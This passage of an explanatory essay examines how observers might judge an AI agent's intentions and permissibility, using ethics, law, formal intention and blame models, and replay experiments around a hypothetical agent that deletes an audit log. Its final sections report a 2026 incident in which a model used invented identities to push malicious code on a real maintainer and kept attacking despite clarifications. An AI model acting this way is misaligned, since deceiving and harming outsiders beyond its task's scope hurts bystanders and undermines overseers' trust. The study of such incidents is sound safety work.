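Wołk also describes two pilots invented by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. One bombs a weapons factory purely for money and doesn't care about the civilians nearby. The other has no interest in money and bombs civilians because he thinks it will end the war with the fewest deaths. The selfish pilot arguably reasons worse, but supporters of double effect can still regard the altruistic pilot's raid as the impermissible one. This suggests that, contrary to what Scanlon's diagnosis implies, they aren't simply mistaking bad reasoning for a wrong act.

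McMahan doesn't think other people must prevent every act done with a bad intention. A commander may send a terror bomber to destroy a target that justifies the raid if he is the only competent pilot available. McMahan would also rather prevent 101 accidental deaths than 100 murders. Someone deciding whether to interrupt the disk agent should therefore think mainly about the effects, even if its intention affects whether the deletion is permissible. A hostile aim would still be evidence of what the agent might do next.

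A Kantian judge would ask about the agent's maxim, the principle it acts on, which includes its purpose. Someone who deletes a log on the maxim "destroy records that could embarrass me" can't consistently want everyone to do the same, since they also rely on other people's records. "Delete files nobody needs" passes this test much more easily. An agent could delete the same folder on either maxim, so the judge can't work out from the deletion alone which one to test. But Kantians don't condemn every act done from a poor motive, such as charging customers fair prices only because it is good for business.

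### Judging by the facts or by the evidence

Disagreements about permissibility may also come from using "permissible" in different senses. *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter, 2011) describes a doctor whose evidence indicates that treatment A will cure a patient and treatment B will kill him, but the reverse is true. Someone who knows the facts would want the doctor to choose B, but she would be reckless to choose it given her evidence.

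*Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out Derek Parfit's three senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong assuming the agent's beliefs were true, and in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong assuming the beliefs supported by the evidence were true. Giving a patient a treatment can therefore be wrong relative to the facts but permissible relative to the doctor's evidence.

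Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, similarly disagree about whether actual or expected results matter. Suppose losing the only copy of the log would do 100 units of harm and losing the temporary files would do 1. The disk agent's evidence makes it 90% likely that the log has a copy elsewhere. Deleting the log then has an expected harm of 10, so judged by expected results, the agent should delete the temporary files instead. If a copy does exist, deleting the log does no harm and has the better actual result, but only by luck. The agent would have to be more than 99% sure of a copy before deleting the log had the better expected result.

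An observer who considers motives irrelevant may therefore still need to know what the agent knew. Scanlon's principle of war, for example, refers to expected deaths and adequate precautions, so a judge must find out what the pilot had reason to expect. For the disk agent, the judge would need to know the folder's name, whether the agent had opened it, and whether it could have searched for copies. An AI agent's inputs are often on record, so these facts are easier to establish than they would be for a person. The record won't show whether the agent understood what it read, but only a belief-relative judgement depends on that.

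The table applies each position to the original example, in which the agent could have deleted the temporary files and the log had no copy.

| Position | What the judge needs to know | Verdict on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rule against deleting audit logs | The act and the instructions | Impermissible |
| Double effect | What the agent intended and foresaw, and its alternatives | Impermissible if it knew the log would be lost |
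| Thomson | The facts | Impermissible, whatever the agent believed |
| Scanlon | What the agent had reason to expect | Impermissible unless it had good reason to think a copy existed |
| Kantian test | The agent's maxim | Depends on its purpose |
| Actual results | What the deletion cost | Wrong |
| Expected results | The evidence and what was at stake | Wrong unless a copy was almost certain |

The judge can apply the plain rule without considering what the agent believed or intended. An agent that mistook the log for a duplicate still broke the rule, though it may have an excuse.

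### Why an inferred preference is not a verdict

Inverse reinforcement learning could supply some of this information, but not the moral standard. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. It can buy the trinket or steal it, with a penalty of 100 if it is caught. Stealing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 30%. An observer could infer all these rewards correctly, but a machine that adopted them would steal under the same conditions.

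Similarly, finding that the disk agent values the log's absence at 2 units may reveal a motive, but the observer still needs a moral requirement to compare the act with and a view about whether motives affect permissibility.

Arnold and colleagues go further and argue that some norms can't be expressed by a reward function fitted to behaviour. People judge an action partly by its history and by what the agent would have done in other circumstances, whereas a standard reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose a user wants the disk agent to clear two scratch folders in turn, but the observer's model of the state includes only the fact that the disk is full. No reward function in that model can make taking turns score higher than every policy without memory. A policy without memory can do no better than pick a folder at random, which breaks the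 rule half the time.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested this with a simulated care robot. The robot had to start giving care when a patient consented and stop when the patient withdrew consent. Each signal had a 10% chance of occurring at each step, and the state didn't record which signal had come last. They demonstrated the correct behaviour and used Ng and Russell's original IRL algorithm to learn from it. In each of 500 trials, the resulting policy gave unwanted care or withheld wanted care in 30% to 70% of steps.

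Kasenberg and colleagues agree that adding the patient's current consent to the state would solve the problem, but they argue that designers can't know in advance which parts of the past will matter for a norm the machine hasn't learned yet. If the state included the whole history, no state would ever occur twice, so the machine would have nothing to generalise from.

They prefer to infer explicit rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "after consent, give care until consent is withdrawn". Their method adds the memory that each candidate rule needs. But searching through possible rules is slow, and they didn't show that the method could recover the consent rule from demonstrations. They also acknowledge that other methods could learn a reward function and the necessary memory together. Reward machines, for example, add a small memory to the reward function so that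 the reward for an action can depend on the stage of the task.

The objection about history therefore applies only to reward functions with too little memory. The objection about counterfactuals is also too strong, since an inferred reward function can predict choices in new situations to the extent that the data identify it. But even a model with a perfect memory could only show whether the robot respects consent or regularly ignores it, not that consent matters.

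### Reasonable care and risk

Courts often have to judge people without knowing what they were thinking. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose applying the methods courts use in such cases to AI. They argue that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so laws that require intention could let the people who use these programs escape liability.

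They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts should instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. If a human in the same role would face a stricter standard, such as a financial adviser's duty to clients, that standard should also apply to the AI. Otherwise a company could lower its duty of care by replacing a person with a machine.

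Ayres and Balkin explain that the law considers people's mental states partly to protect their freedom. A speaker who might be punished for an innocent mistake may decide to say nothing. Today's AI programs have no such freedom to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give them the benefit of a subjective standard.

A court could rule on the disk agent without deciding which of the three explanations was true. It would ask whether the company had given the agent unnecessary access to audit logs, tested it on misleadingly named folders, and kept a copy of the log elsewhere. Ayres and Balkin compare faulty AI design to defective products, for which courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. Blocking access to audit folders would take little effort and prevent a serious loss, so a company would find it hard to defend not doing it.

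The claim that AI has no intentions is open to dispute. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, object that the law has never treated intent simply as a fact about someone's mind. In a well-known American case, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he was joking, but the court enforced it because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes while holding humans responsible for it. In practice their proposal is close to Ayres and Balkin's presumption, which would work just as well if AI programs did have intentions.

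It may be harder to find someone to hold responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human who can bear responsibility. A duty of reasonable care achieves little if nobody can say who owed it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, which would constrain the agent's conduct as well as the people behind it.

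Whether someone has met an objective standard is also a different question from whether an act is permissible. A company may take every reasonable precaution and still deploy an agent that wants logs deleted. A court could rightly find the company not liable, but the user would have good reason to stop using the agent.

### Whether the instruction authorised the action

A user can also ask whether the agent had permission. Answering this requires knowing the instruction, the context and the action, but not the agent's reasoning. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests such judgements with 156 short scenarios, each proposing an action for an AI agent. The possible responses are to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. In one scenario, a user wants the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user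 can restore it for 30 days, seems to fall within the instruction, but permanently deleting it may not. The disk agent has a harder choice, because files in the trash usually still take up space.

Three computer science students labelled every scenario. All three agreed on 79, they split two to one on 70, and they reached no majority on the other 7. People can therefore disagree about what the agent should do even when they see the same instruction and action and its motives aren't in question.

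Most scenarios came in pairs that were meant to differ in one feature. In 12 pairs, the user either asked for the proposed action or asked for something narrower, such as reviewing a calendar instead of moving a meeting. With the narrower request, the share of student votes for acting fell from 81% to 53%. The rate at which the ten AI models in the study chose to act fell much further, by 78 to 100 percentage points. A model used as an outside judge might therefore condemn actions that many people would accept.

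A judge can often agree with people without responding to the right features. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, and it matched the students' majority label 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of pairs.

A model's judgements also predict its own conduct poorly. When the models carried out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools, all of them asked the user for permission or information less often than they had chosen to ask for permission when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The task version hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drop. Still, the disk agent might delete a log without asking,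 even after saying that it should ask first.

Explicit rules removed most of the difficulty. Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that determined whether to act or ask, and their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97% and 100%. In all six errors, a model asked when it should have acted, because of a detail such as a legal hold that the policy didn't treat as a reason to ask. A written rule against deleting audit logs should therefore be easy for an agent to follow and for an observer to apply, as long as both can recognize an audit log even when it is in a folder with a name like "backup_copy".

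## Inferring intention from an action

A judge who accepts double effect has to separate what an agent intended from what it merely foresaw. Formal accounts do this by checking whether the agent would have made the same choice if the effect were going to happen anyway. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, although he knows he will.

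Some legal definitions of intention are broader than the one double effect requires, because they include side effects that the agent considers almost certain. Under these definitions, someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it intends to kill the passengers.

### A definition in steps

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turned the counterfactual question into a definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. It works as follows:

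1. Describe what the agent believes and values. Its beliefs are probabilities over causal models, and its utility function gives a number to every complete outcome.
2. Choose a reference set of alternatives to compare with the action $a$ that the agent took.
3. Pick some effects $O$ and suppose that they will turn out as $a$ would make them, whatever the agent does.
4. Check whether some alternative $a'$ is now at least as good as $a$ was: $EU(a) \le \max_{a'} EU(a' \text{ with } O \text{ fixed})$, where $EU$ is the agent's expected utility.
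5. If so, and if no smaller part of $O$ would be enough, the agent intended to affect everything in $O$.
6. Of the results the agent thought possible for those effects, it intended the one it values most.

Step 6 covers actions that fail to achieve what the agent intended. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. Even if the patient dies, the surgeon intended a cure.

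In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and going to jail is worth −200. If he puts the chance of jail at 10%, planting the bomb is worth $100 - 20 = 80$ and not planting it is worth 0. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 100, so Louis wouldn't plant it, which means he intends to kill Rufus. If Sibella were going to die anyway, not planting it would still be worth 0, so he would plant it regardless, which means he doesn't intend to kill her.

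Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to Louis. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. If only one of the two were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 50, so he would still plant it to cause the other death. Considering each death separately would therefore suggest that he intends neither. If both were going to die anyway, not planting the bomb would be worth 100, so under step 5 he intends both deaths.

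The disk agent's obvious alternative was to delete the temporary files. To infer its intention, we ask whether it would still have preferred to delete the other folder if the log had not been in it. An agent that wanted the log gone would not, so it intended to lose the record. The mistaken agent would have made the same choice without the log, because it thought it was deleting duplicates and wanted to keep the temporary files. The indifferent agent considered the folders equally good to delete from the start, so the log does not explain its choice.

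### What depends on the person building the model

The answer can change with the reference set. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. A second job would pay the same but please his parents instead. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the second job, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, the indifferent disk agent intended to free space if the comparison is with doing nothing, but not if it is with deleting the temporary files, which would have freed just as much.

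The choice of variables matters even more. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one man. In the "loop" version, the side track rejoins the main one, so the five survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, that person intends the death.

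The same thing happens if deleting the log is the only way to keep the hospital's software running. A well-meaning agent intends only to remove the folder if removing it and losing the record are separate variables, but it also intends to lose the record if a single variable covers both. Whoever chooses the variables therefore decides the answer, perhaps without noticing, so the definition doesn't solve the problem of closeness.

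Ward and colleagues found a different fault, in step 6. Suppose an algorithm recommends videos to keep a user watching, and it gets its highest reward when the user falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm can't influence. Step 6 picks the best possible result, so it implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep, rather than to watch the videos it chose. In Ward and colleagues' version, the observer fixes an outcome only in the circumstances where that outcome gave the agent a reason to act. They prove that, in this version, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

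### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention. Let $\delta$ be how much more likely the agent's action made a bad outcome than some alternative would have, or zero if it made the outcome no more likely. Let $c$ be the extra cost to the agent of taking that alternative, again with a minimum of zero. The degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

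$$\delta \times \frac{N - c}{N}$$

where $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs. A larger $N$ makes costs count for less. The agent's overall degree is the highest one for any alternative. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, $\delta$ is 1, but $c$ may be close to $N$, so Bob deserves almost no blame.

Suppose again that 1% of deleted logs survive as copies. The disk agent could have deleted the temporary files instead, at no extra cost, and kept the record safe, so its degree of blame is 0.99. If its only alternative had been to ask the user and wait, at a cost of 4 with $N = 10$, its degree of blame would be about 0.59.

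These figures use the true probabilities. If we used the agent's own probabilities instead, an agent that was mistakenly 90% sure another copy existed would have a degree of blame of only 0.10. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't think an agent's own probabilities should always count. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it can kill patients with a certain heart condition, they would judge him by the probabilities he should have had. In the earlier example, opening the folder would have lowered the agent's confidence that another copy existed to 15%, so if it should have looked, its degree of blame is 0.85.

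A high degree of blame doesn't mean the agent did wrong. Someone who diverts the trolley to save five people has a degree of 1 for the death of the man on the side track. The measure also gives odd results for groups. If every fisherman in a fleet rightly expects the others to overfish, none can make much difference alone, so each may have a low degree of blame for the collapse of the stock, even though the fleet as a whole has a degree close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the fleet's blame among its members. A company would face the same problem if many copies of its disk agent had each deleted one replica of a log.

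### Inferring intentions in trolley problems

The 2018 definition takes the agent's utilities as known. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents an earlier model in which an observer infers them from the agent's action. The model represents the agent's situation as an influence diagram, which links decisions to the states they affect and those states to utilities. The observer finds the agent's best plan, then removes parts of the diagram to see whether the best plan changes. The agent intends the smallest set of results whose removal changes the plan, and everything else it foresaw is a side effect.

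If the one man were not on the ordinary side track, the agent's plan would be the same, so his death is a side effect. On the loop, the agent has no reason to pull the lever unless the trolley hits the man, so the agent intends the collision as a means, though still not the death. This matches an earlier finding that people consider pulling the lever less permissible on the loop.

The model covers plans as well as single actions. Suppose a trolley is heading for one person. The first switch sends it towards five people, but a second switch can then send it onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks terrible unless the agent means to throw the second. Likewise, an agent might delete a log folder to replace it with a compressed copy it has just made. An observer who sees only the deletion would misjudge it.

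To allow for uncertainty about the agent, the observer starts with prior probabilities for its desires $D$ and for the norms $N$ it follows, such as valuing loved ones more than strangers. Each combination implies an intention $I$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(I,D,N|A) \propto P(A|I)\,P(I|D,N)\,P(D,N)$$

where $A$ is the observed action. If someone diverts a trolley from one stranger towards two, the observer will suspect that he wanted to kill them. If the one person was his brother, there is a more innocent explanation.

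The permissibility rating is a weighted average of a score for intention (80%) and a score for the number of lives saved minus the number lost (20%). The intention score falls as the probability that the agent intended harm rises. With the published settings, diverting a trolley from five people to one is rated about 0.80 if the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent meant to harm the one person, and about 0.24 if the chance is 60%.

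The researchers tested this on 100 people recruited online, using 11 versions of the ordinary side track. Each track held one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother, and the agent always threw the switch. Participants said whether this was permissible, and whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track or in order to save the people on the main track, answering each question separately. Participants found the action more permissible when it saved more lives and less permissible when it killed the brother. In every version, they were more likely to think that he acted to save than to kill. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers, and a simpler model with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

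That close fit covers only a narrow set of cases. The new ratings all concern one track layout, in which everyone knows what the switch does. The researchers had no new data for the loop or for the plan with two switches, and they left dilemmas without trolleys and agents with uncertain beliefs to later work. The model also assumes the agent plans for a single optimistic outcome, with no backup plan.

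The model's rating depends on the observer's prior, which is a further problem when someone uses the model to judge an agent instead of to predict what people will say. In the earlier example, two users with different priors were 3% and 39% confident after the deletion that the agent wanted the log gone, so their intention scores would be about 0.87 and 0.35. An act doesn't become less permissible because a more suspicious person is watching, so the rating is better understood as the observer's confidence in a verdict.

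### Dilemmas beyond the trolley

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write 50 everyday dilemmas. Each came in eight versions, which varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. In one dilemma, an architect called Noor renovates a park, so residents temporarily can't use it. When the harm is unavoidable, the city would have closed the park anyway.

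One hundred people each rated 16 items drawn from ten of the dilemmas, all with mild harms and benefits. The table shows the estimated effects on their ratings, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Effect on permissibility | Effect on intention |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means, not a side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable harm, not unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |

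Whether the harm was avoidable mattered more than whether it was a means or a side effect, which is the distinction at the centre of double effect. The study's materials may partly explain this result. In Noor's case, depriving residents of the park is supposed to be the means of improving it, but the renovation would work just as well if nobody missed the park, so the deprivation is a side effect by the counterfactual test. The difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it did not clearly have the effect the researchers had predicted.

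The loss of the audit log was avoidable, so people will probably rate it as more intentional, whether or not the disk agent wanted it.

The two language models in that study, GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed roughly the same pattern as people, but both are long obsolete. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios. All five judged it permissible to divert the trolley in the ordinary case, and they agreed with one another on 79 scenarios. The other 21 included versions of the case in which someone must push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. An average of only 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed on those 21 scenarios, compared with 6.7 when the models reasoned before answering. An earlier comparison on 27 trolley problems, *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), found that prompts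 to reason often increased disagreement. In Madur's study, reasoning also changed a model's stated moral theory more often than its verdict.

A language model's agreement with people on famous cases may come from memorized text, since textbooks and websites discuss these cases at length. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' ratings matched people's on familiar scenarios but often diverged when a few changed words altered the meaning. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones, while models rated the two about equally. A user who asks a language model to judge the disk agent should check that its answer changes when the relevant facts do.

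### Why bad results look intentional

People's judgements of intention don't follow the counterfactual test either. In Knobe's (2003) *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, the chairman of a company approves a programme purely for profit. He knows that it will affect the environment and says he doesn't care. By the counterfactual test, he intends neither harm nor benefit to the environment, because he would have approved the programme without either. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of this research, reports that about 82% of participants said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the effect was good, 77% said he did not help the environment intentionally. Other researchers have found the same asymmetry in many other cases, in another culture and in children.

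This may be a bias, or the ordinary word "intentionally" may cover more than the formal definitions do. Knobe accepts that ordinary usage doesn't settle which effects are really intentional. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) presents the effect as backward inference, in which people treat suffering as evidence that someone meant to cause it. Some inference of this kind is reasonable, because going ahead despite a known harm shows how little the chairman minds it, while going ahead with a known benefit doesn't show how much he values it. But not minding a harm is different from aiming at it. An agent that knowingly deletes the only copy of a log when it could have deleted temporary files shows that it places little value on the log, but the indifferent agent also places little value on it.

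Language models can learn the same asymmetry. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) asked three families of small open models to rate from 0 to 10 how intentionally someone had caused a side effect. The effect was good in 40 scenarios and bad in 40. The models showed little asymmetry before the further training that turns them into assistants, and clearly more after it. Replacing the activations in one critical layer with those from the earlier version of the model removed the asymmetry.

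### Judging people, machines and designers

Verdicts can also depend on who acted. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 US adults a story about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting the train would save them but kill another miner on a side rail. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. In the version about engineers, the questions were about programming a robot to divert the train.

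| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot "programmed by the company's engineers" | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the robot much as they judged the repairman until the story mentioned its programmers. Approval then fell by about 9 percentage points on whether acting was permissible and by about 10 on whether the robot should act, both statistically significant differences from the plain robot. For the engineers, the fall from the plain robot is clear in "should" answers but borderline in "permissible" answers.

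Chen and Xie suggest that people may object to programming a robot because it turns one tragic choice into a standing policy, or because they don't want a machine making such decisions at all. The study left open whether the engineers had written rules or trained the robot on data, and people might judge an outcome of training less harshly. Nobody dies in the disk example, so the figures may not apply to it, but when a user asks others for a verdict, their answer will probably depend partly on whether the question mentions the company that built the agent.

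### When the agent's utilities and beliefs are also inferred

There is still no agreed formal definition of intention for AI systems. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a standard textbook on multiagent systems called the attempt to find one "the road to hell". Even with an agreed definition, an observer of the disk agent would have to infer its utilities and its causal model, and a conclusion about its intention can't be more certain than those inferences. If there is a 39% chance that the agent wanted the log gone, the chance that it intended to lose it is also 39%.

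The definitions also assume that the agent maximises expected utility. If the disk agent just deletes the first large folder on a list, an observer who applies the definitions may attribute to it an intention it never had.

Ward and colleagues define intention by behaviour, so the observer doesn't need to know the agent's utilities. If an agent changes its behaviour once an outcome is guaranteed, it intended that outcome. They apply this definition to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. An agent trained only with the coin at the far right ignored a coin placed directly in front of it and ran on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end once a coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

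They prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the one based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and departs from its default behaviour only for a strictly higher utility. An indifferent agent that picks folders at random fails the second condition. It may switch folders between runs, and the switch would look like evidence of intention.

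Guaranteeing an outcome can also change what a language model believes. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to translate a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the explosive was named. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

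The disk agent could mislead an observer in the same way. Suppose the user says that the audit log in "backup_copy" will be lost tonight whatever happens. A mistaken agent would learn that the folder holds the log, and might delete the temporary files instead out of caution. Under the behavioural definition, that change would count as evidence that the agent had wanted the log gone. To avoid this, the user would need to guarantee the outcome without telling the agent anything new about the folder.

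Intentions are easier to infer in animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can be fairly sure an animal wants food and safety, whereas researchers still dispute which drives language models have, if any. It also notes that the best evidence of an intention to deceive is an action that contradicts what the agent says it believes, and a model that only talks takes no such actions. But the disk agent does act, and if it said that the folder held duplicates just after changing the folder's backup settings so that no copy would be made, the user would have good evidence against its explanation.

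The counterfactual question also applies to the people who built the agent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition to test whether developers designed a system in order to cause an outcome. A company that sells a disk-cleaning agent would almost certainly have built it the same way if no customer's log had ever been at risk, so the company did not intend the loss of a log, even if the agent did.

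## Testing explanations of an AI's conduct by replaying it

An observer can test an explanation of a software agent's decision by restoring the text the agent was working from, changing one fact in it, and running the agent again. This comes close to returning the agent to the moment before the decision, which is impossible with a person. The observer can then answer the counterfactual questions in the previous section by experiment instead of relying on assumed utilities.

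### How a replay separates explanations

The method has four steps:

1. List the explanations that fit what the agent did.
2. Find a change to the situation on which they predict different behaviour.
3. Restart the agent many times from the same point, with and without the change.
4. Compare how often it takes the action.

The user could restart the disk agent just before the deletion, adding a note that no copy of the log exists and moving the temporary files ahead of the log folder in the list. The table gives invented figures for how often each kind of agent would delete the log folder.

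| Kind of agent | Original situation | Note added | Order changed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the log gone | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Indifferent, picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Indifferent, takes the first large folder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Thinks the files are duplicates | 88% | 10% | 88% | 10% |

Suppose the agent deletes the log folder in 21 of 25 replays with both changes. The odds of hostility against random choice then rise by a factor of about 475. Even a user who initially gave hostility a 2% probability and random choice a 78% probability should now think hostility is about 12 times as likely as random choice.

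Replaying an agent from a saved point can test an explanation of its conduct faster than watching it work. An agent that can see its earlier commands may just repeat them, but each replay starts from the same text with no memory of the others. Replays also show whether the agent's original behaviour was typical or a fluke.

As with guaranteeing an outcome, the agent may learn more from the edit than the user intends. A note that no copy of the log exists also suggests that somebody cares about it, so an obedient agent that is itself indifferent to the log might spare it. It would then look as if the agent had been mistaken about whether a copy existed.

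### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs.

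AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The model used invented identities to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no part in the exercise, to approve the code. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

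At first AISI could not say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Three explanations were open:

- **It believed its targets were simulated.** Its reasoning trace called the people it was targeting "personas".
- **It misread its scope.** Some prompts mistakenly put the intended route off limits, so the model could conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But AISI also saw this kind of conduct in runs where the model had the instructions it needed.
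- **It disregarded harm.** It may have had enough evidence that the maintainer was real and carried on because the attack might solve the exercise.

A model with the first belief should stop when it learns that the maintainer is a real person, and a model that misread its scope should stop when it learns that the maintainer is outside the exercise. A model that disregards harm should continue in both cases.

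### Telling the model that its target was real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran this test for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

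In some replays, the model resumed its task for up to 50 turns while a simulator made up realistic responses, so nothing it did reached the internet. In others, the researchers asked it direct questions. They ran 25 replays of the task at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16 clarifications.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay, where continuing includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting one. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it continued in 3 of 25 replays. The samples are small, but the drop is clear because the 95% intervals for the two rates, 86–100% and about 3–31%, do not overlap.

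The results count against the first two explanations, at least in their simple form. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated or in scope, the clarifications should have stopped it. It mostly obeyed the explicit prohibition, which shows that it read the summary and could act on it, yet facts that should have led it to the same decision made no difference. That pattern fits an agent that gives little weight to harm unless an instruction rules it out better than one determined to hurt the maintainer, which would have ignored the prohibition too.

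The replays are less useful for distinguishing between the first two explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues added the clarifications in random combinations, and a statement that the maintainer is a real person unconnected with the exercise corrects both errors.

The replays also start late. The model reads in the summary that it has already done much of the work on the attack, so the replays measure its willingness to continue more than its willingness to begin. The difference may matter a great deal. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an account of both investigations, reports that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

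### The gap between answers and actions

Mythos 5 could evidently reach the right conclusion from the edited summary, since it did so when asked. There are at least two possible explanations for why it attacked anyway. The model may not have considered harm while it was working. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in their reasoning traces in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked. Alternatively, working on the task may have changed its conclusion. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in the replays with 16 clarifications, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as it got further with the task, although nothing it had found supported the change.

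Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. They were Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. So an observer who measures a model's beliefs by asking it should try several wordings before concluding that it acts against them.

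### Reasons that were no evidence

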